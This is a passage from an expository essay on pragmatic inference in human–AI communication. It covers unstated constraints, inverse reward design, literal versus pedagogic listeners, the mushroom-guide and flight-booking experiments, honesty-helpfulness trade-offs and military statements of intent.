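The speaker can be right to leave out each constraint and still run a considerable risk overall. Suppose a task has 100 independent constraints, and the listener has a 99.5% chance of respecting each one without being told. None is worth mentioning on its own, and mentioning them all would take 100 units of effort to prevent an expected loss of 50 units. But the chance that the listener breaks at least one is 39%.

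The estimate of p is a guess about what someone else knows. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which applies RSA to alerts in a time-critical task, notes that a pragmatic speaker relies on the listener to use his own prior beliefs to fill in what she leaves unsaid, so listeners with different priors can interpret the same message differently. A user who uses the same p for new software as for human assistants may set it too high, which is one way an AI agent could break a limit that nobody stated.

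Speakers have other reasons for leaving things unsaid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on decades of work by economists and lawyers on why contracts leave things out. The parties may not foresee a situation, or may decide that thinking it through and drafting a term would cost too much. Some terms are too hard to describe or verify. The parties may also plan to settle a question later, when they know more. One of them may keep quiet about a risk to protect private information. Their example is a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models and concludes that nobody can feasibly specify the right behaviour for every input.

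### Silence as evidence

How much should a listener read into silence? Let q be his prior probability that the speaker has a certain constraint, and s the probability that a speaker who has it says nothing about it. A speaker without the constraint never mentions it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(constraint | silence) = q × s / (q × s + 1 − q)

Suppose a listener starts with a prior of 0.9 that a speaker has an obvious constraint, and speakers who have it leave it unsaid 95% of the time. Silence lowers the listener's probability only to 0.895. If speakers would expect to have to spell the constraint out, those who have it might stay silent only 20% of the time, and the same silence would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.64. The listener would probably start with a lower prior for a less obvious constraint, and a prior of 0.3 would fall to 0.08.

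A speaker may also stay silent because he never thought of the constraint, which makes his silence weaker evidence that he doesn't hold it. If half of the speakers who hold the unobvious constraint fail to think of it, 60% of all who hold it stay silent, and the listener's probability that the speaker holds it falls from 0.9 to 0.84 rather than to 0.64.

Psychologists have tested this kind of reasoning on letters of reference. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, compare it with reading a railway timetable. If Oxford isn't listed, the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. A reference is less complete, but a maths teacher who thought a pupil was good at maths would usually mention it. A source's silence therefore counts against a claim whenever that silence is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

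In one study, 95 students at Cardiff University rated, from 0 to 100, whether an applicant named James should be accepted to study mathematics. Their ratings fell when his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, but did not change reliably when a tutor who met him once a term wrote the same thing. When the teacher had already praised his mathematics, the remark raised the ratings. The evidence that the referee's expertise matters is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the difference between teacher and tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test. The students also estimated how likely each referee would be to leave out James's ability. A Bayesian prediction from their own estimates, with no fitted parameters, correlated with their ratings at 0.43, which is respectable for individual judgements but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

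Nobody expects a request to list all the speaker's limits, so a listener learns little from what it omits. His conclusion will often stay close to his prior beliefs, so their source matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that pays for each box and doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. She knows that breaking it would violate custom and that her employer, and perhaps a court, would hold her responsible, so she treats avoiding it as an implied term of the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes lacks this knowledge and knocks the vase over. Programming the robot to protect vases wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody would care about a vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to the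 patients.

A listener can also infer preferences from the speaker's surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people easily forget to state preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. In their example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it to avoid the vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Their algorithm computes which reward functions would have made the room's present state likely, given the different ways she could have acted before the robot arrived. It infers that she avoids breaking vases, and the simulated robot goes around the vase.

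The algorithm did better than simpler forms of caution. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot that tried to prevent any change broke the train to stop it moving. The algorithm left the train alone, because the train's position did not help explain Alice's behaviour. But it failed when the vase stood where Alice would never have walked. An intact vase there was no evidence that she had avoided it, so the robot broke it. The simulations also gave the robot full knowledge of how its world worked, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

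How a listener should act depends on the stakes as well as on what he infers. Suppose the speaker would lose 100 units of utility if the listener broke a constraint she has, and 2 if he respected it. He should then respect it whenever he thinks the probability that she has it is above 0.02, even if her silence has made it seem unlikely.

### Stated objectives as evidence

Sometimes a person tries to state her preferences in full, as when an engineer writes a reward function for a robot. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the robot should treat even a reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, the engineer expects the robot to meet grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward function that prefers dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which the function doesn't penalize. She would have had no reason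 to include a penalty, since the function worked equally well without one everywhere she had in mind.

The method assumes that the designer is more likely to state a reward function if it would lead to good results in the situations she was considering:

P(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well a robot following the stated function would do in those situations, as measured by the designer's true reward function, and β sets how reliably she picks a good function to state. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to the speaker in a model of pragmatics because she chooses a reward function for its effects, as a speaker chooses words.

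An invented example shows how context affects what a listener can infer. A traveller tells her agent always to book the cheapest flight. Before hearing this, he thought there was a 0.5 probability that she minded overnight stopovers. She could instead have asked for the cheapest flight without an overnight stopover. If none of the flight lists she had in mind included one, both instructions would have led to the same bookings. She would then have been equally likely to give either instruction, whether or not she minded stopovers, so the agent's estimate stays at 0.5.

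Now suppose that on one list in ten, the cheapest flight has an overnight stopover and saves her 5 compared with the next cheapest. If she doesn't mind stopovers, her rule beats the longer one by 0.5 per trip on average. If she would pay 25 to avoid a stopover, her rule does worse by 2 per trip. With β at 1, she would state the simple rule 62% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, so the agent's probability that she minds falls to about 0.16. Her words are the same in both versions of the story, but the agent can learn about stopovers from them only if she had stopovers in mind.

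To make the robot cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it sample reward functions that were plausible given the stated one, then choose the route whose lowest score across the sample was highest. The designer had seen only grass, dirt and targets when writing the stated function, but 5% of the terrain in the simulated test maps was lava. The robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the stated function exactly. It did less well when the stated function relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for one of the familiar terrains.

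Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious will also avoid good things its designer didn't consider, such as a pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead. They tested the method on simulated designers whose errors fitted the model, so the results don't show how well it works when real people make the mistakes.

A designer can also give more evidence by stating what she wants in several contexts. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each environment, then treats them together as observations of a single true function. This made the designers' task easier and led to better results than asking for one function that would work everywhere. A traveller could give one rule for business trips and another for holidays, and leave the agent to work out the preferences that explain both.

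### When the speaker isn't teaching

All these inferences can go wrong through misspecification, when the listener's model of the speaker doesn't match how she actually chooses her words. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it does more harm to expect a person to teach when she is only pursuing her own goal, or the reverse.

In one example, a robot watches a person walk past a lawn to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It initially thinks this is as likely as not, and the pavement and the grass are equally convenient. If grass is allowed, a person who just wants to get somewhere takes each route half the time, while one who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. The robot sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she isn't teaching, it gives a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed.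 If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, which may be wrong because she may just have been going somewhere.

Milli and Dragan call people and robots of these kinds "literal" and "pedagogic". Their literal robot still infers preferences by Bayes' rule, so it resembles an agent who assumes that α is 1 more than it does the literal listener in RSA. They prove that in any task where person and robot share the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

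1. Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof has three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. Second, a pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to help the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with her as with a literal person. Third, the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot does no better with that person. Mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is therefore at least as bad as the reverse mistake.

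A listener can still do better by expecting teaching. Suppose the agent in the flight example has heard "JetBlue" once and must choose between a late JetBlue flight and an early Delta one. He gains 1 if he books the right flight, loses 1.5 if he books the wrong one, and gets 0 if he stops to ask. An agent who assumes α is 0.5 is 70% sure of JetBlue and books it. He gains 0.25 on average if he is right about α, and loses 0.25 on average if α is really 1. An agent who assumes α is 1 always asks, and gets 0 in both cases. The ranking holds, but the first agent does better on average if more than half of his customers choose their words with their preferences in mind.

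Milli and Dragan also tested the literal and pedagogic robots on data from 60 people who moved through a grid towards a goal, over coloured tiles that were either harmless or took away points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theory predicts, the worst pairing was the pedagogic robot with people who weren't teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot used an established model of how people teach, tuned to human demonstrations, and it did better than the literal robot when simulated people followed that model exactly.

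People differ, which explains part of the result. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. The data come from movements on a grid, and speakers may follow models of word choice more or less closely than these participants followed a model of teaching.

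Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and yet support worse inferences. Their proof uses a small set of invented data, adapted here to flights. Three travellers care about the airline, and two of them say "the JetBlue flight" while one says "that one". Six care about the time, and four of them say "the early flight" while two say "that one". An agent who knows how often each group uses each phrase, but assumes the groups are equally common, learns nothing from "that one" because a third of each group says it. An agent who makes the same assumption, but wrongly believes that two thirds of the time-minded travellers say "that one", will think the speaker more likely to care about the time and will be right in two cases out of three.

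In this example, the less accurate model performs better because its error happens to offset another of the agent's errors. He thinks the two kinds of traveller are equally common, but two thirds of the requests come from time-minded travellers. If he knew that, the accurate model would work better. The example shows that improving one part of a listener's model can make his conclusions worse if another part is still wrong, but it gives no reason to prefer inaccurate models in general.

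### Inferring the horizon

Sumers and colleagues respond to this objection by letting the listener work out what kind of speaker he is dealing with. If he knew her horizon H, he could simply use the speaker model for that horizon. Their latent-horizon listener doesn't know it, so he considers several horizons and weights each by how well it explains her words:

L(w | u) ∝ Σ S(u | w, H) × P(H) × P(w)

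The sum runs over the possible horizons, and P(H) is the prior probability of each. A listener can infer the horizon because speakers with different horizons tend to say different kinds of things. For example, a second guide who knows what all the mushrooms are worth might overhear the first one talking to a tourist. She knows that the first guide is choosing among "take the spotted red one", "blue is −2" and "green is +2", and beforehand she considers horizons of one to four equally likely. With the values worked out earlier for this patch and β at 10, she is 82% sure that the horizon is one if she hears the instruction, and 85% sure that it is three or more if she hears "green is +2".

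The tourist has a harder task, because he has to infer the horizon and the weights together. Sumers and colleagues simulated a tourist who gave equal prior probability to horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. They gave him either an instruction to take the spotted red mushroom or a description that pointed to the same one. Either way, he concluded that he should take it. After the instruction, he thought a short horizon more likely and drew limited conclusions about the weights. After the description, he thought a longer horizon more likely and singled out spots as valuable in general.

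A listener who guesses the horizon wrongly can gain less. Suppose a tourist hears "take the spotted red one" and assumes that the guide was thinking only of later patches. He would conclude that spotted red mushrooms are the best of all nine kinds, and so that red is the best colour. In later patches he would gain about 0.46 on average, compared with 0.76 if he had assumed a horizon of one and 0.25 if he had taken the words literally. But when Sumers and colleagues averaged over all 84 starting patches, with speakers whose horizon was one, a listener who assumed a longer horizon did worse than a literal listener. The latent-horizon listener avoided this loss, but he gained less than a listener who knew the true horizon because he drew more cautious conclusions.

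This answers only part of Milli and Dragan's objection. The listener no longer has to guess the horizon, but he still assumes that the speaker follows the model at some horizon, and people may depart from it in other ways. For example, a speaker may be honest, whereas the modelled speaker exaggerates when it helps. A listener who relies on the model and hears that spots are worth 1 still thinks it quite possible that they are worth 2. If the speaker is honest, he is ignoring information that she gave him directly.

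The method also needs wording that hints at the horizon, and "the JetBlue flight" gives very little hint. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the traveller only wants her flight booked (α = 1) or is only describing her preferences (α = 0). After one "JetBlue" request, he puts the chance that the airline matters at 0.7, as before, but he has learned nothing about α. A second "JetBlue" request raises the chance that the airline matters to 0.80 and the chance that she is describing her preferences to 0.62. If her second request is for "the early flight" instead, the chance that the airline matters returns to 0.5 and the chance that she is describing her preferences falls to 0.26. He can thus learn from repeated requests how much to trust her wording, as long as he also considers that she might name the airline purely out of habit.

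## Experiments on what speakers choose to say

The horizon model predicts that a speaker will name an action when the listener has one choice to make and describe features when he has several. To test this, Sumers and colleagues had people play the guide in the mushroom game. They recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks.

### The mushroom guides

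Each guide advised 28 fictional tourists. The guide could see the patch where the tourist was about to pick mushrooms, and knew whether he would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone, for a horizon of one, two or four choices. The guide could not see the later patches. The guide could give an instruction by clicking "Instruct Them" and choosing a mushroom from drop-down menus, or a description by clicking "Teach Them" and choosing a feature and a value. The model allows 30 descriptions but only nine instructions, so people might have avoided describing just because it took more effort. Sumers and colleagues therefore cut the descriptions to 16 by leaving out the neutral features and the value 0.

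The guides sent 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions, 2,772 messages in all. They favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when he had two or four. Nearly all the guides used both. The number is 96 of 99 according to the paper's main text but 93 according to its appendix, which also counts three guides who only instructed and three who only described. Guides differed a good deal in how strongly they favoured instructions, but almost all described more when the tourist had more patches to visit.

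What guides said changed most when the horizon went from one patch to two. The chi-squared statistic for that change was 336, compared with only 40 for the change from two patches to four, with about the same number of messages in each comparison. The model also predicts a smaller second change, because the weight on later patches rises from 0 to a half and then only to three quarters. But guides could have produced much the same pattern with a simple rule, such as naming a mushroom if the tourist would visit only one patch and describing a feature otherwise. The evidence that they adjusted gradually is the second change, which was barely significant (p = 0.04).

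The training also gave the guides much of the answer, because it explained how tourists act on each kind of message and asked the guides to keep the tourist's itinerary in mind. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about the horizon when someone has explained how it matters, but a traveller who phones a booking agent gets no such explanation.

Other features of the design limit what the experiment can show about ordinary requests. The menus, like the model, gave each mushroom only one name, so the experiment can't show how people choose between "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight". The guides worked from an exact table of values assigned by the experimenters, whereas few travellers could say what an airline is worth to them in points. The guides never learned what the tourists picked, so the data show only their first ideas of what would help. Each tourist also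 got only one message, as in the model.

### What a listener could learn from the guides

Sumers and colleagues passed the guides' messages to several modelled listeners instead of human tourists, and calculated how much each listener would gain per choice, averaged over all 84 possible patches. Choosing at random would gain nothing on average, and choosing perfectly would gain 1.75.

They also gave the messages to simulated learners, which then learned from experience. At each patch, the learner draws one reward function at random from those it still treats as plausible, takes the mushroom that would be best under that function, and updates its beliefs from the noisy reward it receives. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best mushroom available.

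| Listener | Gain per later choice | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of one | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of four | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Latent-horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All the pragmatic listeners did better than the literal one. Of the two fixed horizons, four was safer to assume than one. This need not contradict Milli and Dragan's warning against expecting people to teach, because their ranking doesn't measure how common teaching is. Here, about two thirds of the tourists had later patches to visit, so most guides had a reason to say something of general use.

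The listener who had to infer the horizon gained 0.01 more than the one who knew it. Sumers and colleagues explain that people didn't follow the theory exactly, even when the experiment fixed their horizon. Some guides gave an instruction to a tourist with four patches to visit, and a listener does better to treat such a guide as short-sighted, regardless of the itinerary's length. But the difference depends on β, the speaker's assumed consistency. The table uses a β of 3, which Sumers and colleagues chose because it worked well on these same messages. At 2 the two listeners tie, and at 1 the listener who knows the horizon is ahead by 0.02. The significance tests also treat the 2,772 messages as independent, though they came from only 99 people. The safer conclusion is that a listener loses very little by having to infer the horizon.

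Nearly all the benefit of pragmatic inference came from instructions. The latent-horizon listener gained 0.42 more per choice from an instruction than the literal listener did, because he could work out which features the guide must value, but he gained 0.07 less from a description. By these figures, a listener who reasoned about instructions but simply believed descriptions would have averaged about 0.98, more than any listener in the table.

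Advice still helped learners who could find out for themselves. A single message reduced regret from 12.14 to 9.42 at best, or by 22%. The literal learner benefited least, partly because it kept following an instruction after experience had revealed a better option. If told to take the solid green mushroom, it kept doing so even when a better, spotted green one grew nearby. This happened often because 57% of the instructions named something other than the best of the nine kinds. Sumers and colleagues call the simulation settings arbitrary and note that noisier rewards would make advice more valuable, so the 22% applies only to this game.

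### Why the guides told the truth

The loss on descriptions occurs because the model wrongly predicts that guides will exaggerate when that helps the tourist. A listener who relies on the model therefore doubts even true values. The human guides almost always gave the true value, even though only four of the 16 descriptions on the menu were true.

The attention checks may have encouraged the guides a little to give true values, by suggesting that accuracy was the point. On eight extra trials, the guides had to describe a given feature as worth either +1 or −1, and Sumers and colleagues dropped anyone who gave the wrong value more than once. The checks did not weed out exaggerators, because they offered no chance to exaggerate.

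The mushroom game is a signaling bandit, a term Sumers and colleagues used in their 2021 simulations. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a player chooses repeatedly among options with different payoffs. In a signaling bandit, one player knows the payoffs and sends a message to another, who chooses. The message can be true without helping the second player choose well, or helpful despite being false.

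How often a simulated speaker lied depended on how she defined helping the listener. One speaker wanted him to take the single best option, and she told the truth 33% of the time. Another cared about his expected points, and she told the truth 36% of the time. In one patch, the first speaker got the listener to take the best option with probability 0.74, and he earned 0.46 points on average. In the same patch, the second speaker steered him away from the worst option, so he took the best one with probability only 0.63 but earned 0.48 points on average. Neither speaker resembled the human guides.

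In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance*, Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how people weigh the two aims. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, set out the same model and later gave the task to language models. The speaker scores each utterance u by

U(u) = λ × Helpfulness(u) + (1 − λ) × Truth(u)

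Helpfulness is the reward the listener can expect from the options in view, called the present value in the horizon model. Truth is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The weight λ ranges from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about helping.

In the first experiment, people advised a tourist by choosing freely among all 30 descriptions. In the second, they saw one statement and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Liu and colleagues give examples of the conflicts this sets up. "Red is +1" is false, because red is worth 0, but it draws the tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. "Spots are +1" is true, but in some patches it would lead him to a spotted blue mushroom worth −1. In each experiment, some participants had instructions to put truth first, some to put helpfulness first, and others no such guidance. Linglib's *Signaling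 Bandits*, which restates the model in formal code, lists the values of λ that fitted best:

| | Truth first | No guidance | Helpfulness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of statement | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Say it or stay silent | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the second experiment, people without guidance were more willing to say something false the more it would help, so they did not always put honesty first. People instructed to help still took honesty into account.

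The formula also explains the mushroom guides' honesty. Suppose a patch holds a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. If the guide truthfully says that spots are worth 1, the tourist in the full model gains 0.774 on average. If she falsely says 2, he gains 0.988. With λ at 0.55, the extra 0.214 raises her score by 0.12, but saying something false instead of something true lowers it by 0.9. She would therefore tell the truth, and would still do so with λ at 0.85.

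Now suppose the guide can only say "red is +1" or stay silent. If she stays silent, the tourist picks at random and loses 0.67 on average. If she speaks, he nearly always picks a red mushroom and gains about 0.41. The falsehood is therefore worth 1.08 to him, five times as much as the exaggeration was. People with the same values can tell useful falsehoods in one experiment and almost none in another, because a guide who can choose from the full set of statements can usually find a true one that helps nearly as much.

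Everyday talk has similar cases. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people asked for the time often round it to a multiple of five minutes, but give the exact time to someone setting a watch. The rounded answer is slightly false, but it does no harm to someone who only wants to know if he is late.

The weight λ is harder to interpret. When participants got no guidance, it was 0.55 in one task and 0.75 in the other, so it can't be a fixed trait that a listener could measure once and reuse. It seems to reflect what people think the situation calls for. If λ has to be fitted separately for each situation, the formula describes behaviour well after the fact but predicts less in advance. A listener can still take a description at face value when the speaker had other true and useful things to say.

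In the first experiment, people also seemed to prefer positive statements to negative ones, judging by what the formula failed to explain. Linglib includes an optional penalty for negative statements, but the horizon model does not. In the worked example, the model's guide says "blue is −2" at a horizon of two, but this scores only slightly higher than "green is +2" (0.732 to 0.643), so even a small penalty for negative statements would reverse the choice.

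*No Such Thing as the Average Listener* distinguishes two ways a listener can work out what a speaker is after when her signal is ambiguous. In belief-driven communication, he considers what else she could have said about the world, as in RSA. In action-driven communication, he considers what the two of them could do. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box says "the door" in a room with two doors. A listener might reason that she would have said "the glass door" if she had meant that one, or he might open the door she is walking towards. The second way doesn't require him to reason about why she chose her words, but it tells him little about her preferences.

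### Telling and showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) let some teachers write their own messages, which the mushroom guides could not do. It compared teaching in words with teaching by demonstration in a live two-player game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around the screen and collect objects, each worth +1 or −1. Only the teacher could see the values. After each round, some teachers sent a chat message, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. The ten rounds had different layouts but the same underlying rule, so the learner had to generalise.

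The rule linked an object's value to its colour, shape and fill. In the simplest version, only one feature mattered, so that all blue objects might be good and all pink ones bad. Harder versions combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". At the end, learners stated the value of each of the eight possible objects. Among the 208 pairs who finished, those who used language did better than those who used demonstrations, especially when the rule was harder. The fitted regression implies that language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rule and 3.6 for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045).

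A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why language had done better. Half of the teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who taught in words could still write anything, but they had to refer to particular objects, with phrases like "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners did much worse. Even with the simplest rule, these pairs scored fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations. Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations, since a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they have in common.

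The teachers in both groups used language, but their words helped in later rounds only if they described features. A message about the top left corner works like an instruction to take the spotted red mushroom, and is of little use once the layout changes. The study also fills part of a gap left by the mushroom experiment, because most teachers who could see the features chose to write about them without a menu to prompt them. But it did not vary the horizon, so we can't tell whether they would have written differently for a learner with one round to play.

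Of 1,430 replays, 75% earned the highest score possible in that round, so most teachers showed the rule simply by playing well, not by designing a route to teach it. A learner who assumed that the teacher had chosen each object to teach something would have inferred too much from the route. Milli and Dragan found a similar problem with the people who moved through their grid.

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, found that demonstration is more robust than explanation to differences in what teacher and learner perceive. For example, if an agent sees only fares and times, a traveller who wants a "comfortable" flight might do better to point to three flights she has liked than to describe what she wants.

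Some support also comes from simulations. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained neural networks to teach one another in a signaling bandit, with no shared code at the start. Demonstration worked better in the simplest settings, but language became more effective as the task got harder, because it generalised better to situations the learner had not seen. The networks had no habits of human speech, so language's advantage seems to come at least partly from the structure of the problem.

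### When the plan breaks down

Armies face the same problem, because fighting can make an order impossible or pointless to carry out. US Army orders therefore also state the commander's intent, which explains what the operation should achieve. The order is like an instruction for the patch in view in the mushroom game, and the intent is like a description that applies to the other patches.

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* reports an exercise that tested whether statements of intent work. Four battalion commanders each received a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. Each had a week to write orders, including a statement of intent, for their four company commanders. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, and thought they were simply practising this task. An investigator then gave each company commander two reports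 of unexpected events. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, it had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck states that the intent statements contained enough information to deal with both.

The battalion commanders said in advance how they expected their subordinates to respond, then judged the actual responses. They found a match in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. In three of these, the officer had misread the situation but happened to reach the expected decision. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was thinking along the right lines. Excluding those six matches leaves 11 of 32, or 34%.

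The stricter count is arguably too strict. An intent statement is meant to let officers serve the commander's purpose by other means, so the three cases of sound thinking could fairly count as successes. That would give 14 of 32 (44%), still less than half.

Officers who matched their commander's intent referred to the statement of intent when deciding, and those who failed generally didn't. Some of the failures had little to do with interpretation. One officer ordered a move without enough time to complete it, and others waited for more information or overlooked what they had. But some officers kept to their assigned task even though events nearby threatened the battalion's aim, much as the literal learner kept picking solid green mushrooms. In other cases the commander and the subordinate disagreed about the meaning of a military term. If they define "delay" differently, even a clear statement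 of intent can lead to the wrong action.

Shattuck also points out that a subordinate needs the intent statement only when events depart from the plan, and by then the situation the commander had in mind when writing it has changed too. The mushroom game leaves out this difficulty because the tourist's later patches always hold the same nine kinds of mushroom at the same values.

The exercise had no group of officers working without an intent statement, so it can't show how much the statements helped. Sixteen company commanders are also too few to show much about who succeeds. They had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer showed no sign of being better at judging what their commander wanted.

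## Dialogues over repeated rounds

The mushroom guides sent each tourist one message and never saw the result. A traveller who uses the same travel agent every month can see what the agent books, explain more if the booking is wrong, and say less once the agent gets it right. Lin and colleagues had pairs of strangers book flights over several rounds to see how much a listener could learn about the customer's preferences. Psychologists have long had pairs identify the same odd shapes repeatedly to see how their wording changes.

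### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired a customer with an assistant. Each pair played six games of six rounds. Every game had a new reward function, which only the customer could see. The function gave a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of eight features, which covered things like airline and price.

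In every round, both players saw three new flights. In the first round, the customer described the one she wanted. From the second round on, the assistant could either book a flight without a new description or ask her for one. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than asking once the assistant is more than 64% sure, so the customer benefited from teaching him enough to reach that confidence. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances, or about three per game, so customers said nothing in nearly half of the rounds.

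The nearsighted requests included "jetblue one", and the farsighted ones included "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" "Anything but american" was both, since it narrowed down the list in view and stated a lasting dislike.

The form of a sentence doesn't reliably show how much it reveals. After a customer said "the cheaper the better," which sounds like a general description of her tastes, a listener who considered only which flight she wanted did 37 percentage points better on new flights than one who considered only her words. This is because the flight gives some evidence about all eight features, and her words cover only one.

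Lin and colleagues compared listeners by giving each one the customers' requests from real games. After each request, the listener updated its estimate of the reward function using the Bayesian rule described earlier. The researchers then tested each listener on 1,000 random sets of three flights, with no further help from the customer.

| What the listener uses | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 33.3% |
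| Only the flight the customer asked for (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only her wording (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever of the two single sources works better in that round | 62.9% |

A listener who knew three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the other five, would score 60.2%. The listener who used both sources did almost as well with a rough idea of many weights.

### Why wording helps early and choices help later

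Customers tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about, so even one request could reveal the most important weights. But they also tended to repeat the same features in later rounds, whereas each new choice of flight gave fresh evidence about every feature.

Over several rounds, a customer's choices can reveal about as much as their words, as a rough calculation shows. If each of eight weights can take five values, there are 390,625 possible reward functions. One choice among three flights leaves, on average, at least a third of them possible, because many different preferences would lead to the same choice. If the customer's words revealed two weights exactly, only one in 25 would remain. Saying the same thing in the next two rounds would rule out nothing more, but three choices could together leave as few as one in 27.

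The results fit this account. Adding wording to choices helped at every stage, though generally less as requests accumulated. Adding choices to wording made a statistically significant difference only after five or more requests. That finding comes from fewer than 50 cases, because few test games had that many requests.

The experiment also understates what choices can reveal. A real booking site would record which flight the customer bought, but the listener had to work out from her words which one she meant, and it was right only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds in which it had picked the wrong flight, the combined listener's lead over the wording-only one after six requests grew from about two points to six.

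### What the flight game supports

The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of 12%, compares the combined listener with the one that used only the chosen flights. The combined listener beat the one that used only wording by just 1.3 points. Lin and colleagues found that this gain was statistically significant, but they tested the listeners on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had understood each other best. A listener would probably do worse with ordinary customers, and the gain might be larger or smaller. Lin and colleagues also fixed α at 0.5 rather than estimating it, so we can't infer from the result how much weight customers gave to each motive.

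A larger gain came from considering what else the customer might have said. Two listeners that guessed preferences from the wording alone scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The listener that modelled how likely each kind of customer was to use those words scored 57.8%.

The 62.9% for switching between sources is an upper limit, because a listener could reach it only by knowing in advance which source would work better. Picking the better of two imperfect guesses in hindsight also raises the score, even if customers never switch between motives. Still, the result suggests that a listener who could tell nearsighted requests from farsighted ones would score higher.

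Lin and colleagues also suggest that people who deal with each other repeatedly choose words that will help the listener later. They offer this as an intuition, and they tested only a model of the listener. Customers could have produced equally useful wording by mentioning whatever mattered most to them, without thinking about later rounds. Nobody played a one-round version for comparison. The instructions also told customers to hope that the assistant would learn their tastes, and gave the example of an assistant who knows that "Bob hates redeyes". If customers did plan ahead, the instructions may have been the reason.

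The game could have provided a better test of the horizon model. A customer has five rounds left after the first and none after the last, so the model predicts that she will describe her tastes early and only name a flight at the end. The listener used the same α in every round, so its accuracy doesn't test this prediction. A clear shift from long descriptions to short requests would still be hard to interpret, because people also shorten what they say over repeated rounds when they have no preferences to convey.

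### How partners shorten their descriptions

The classic evidence comes from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with a screen between the partners. Each student had the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric pieces. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in a certain order. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

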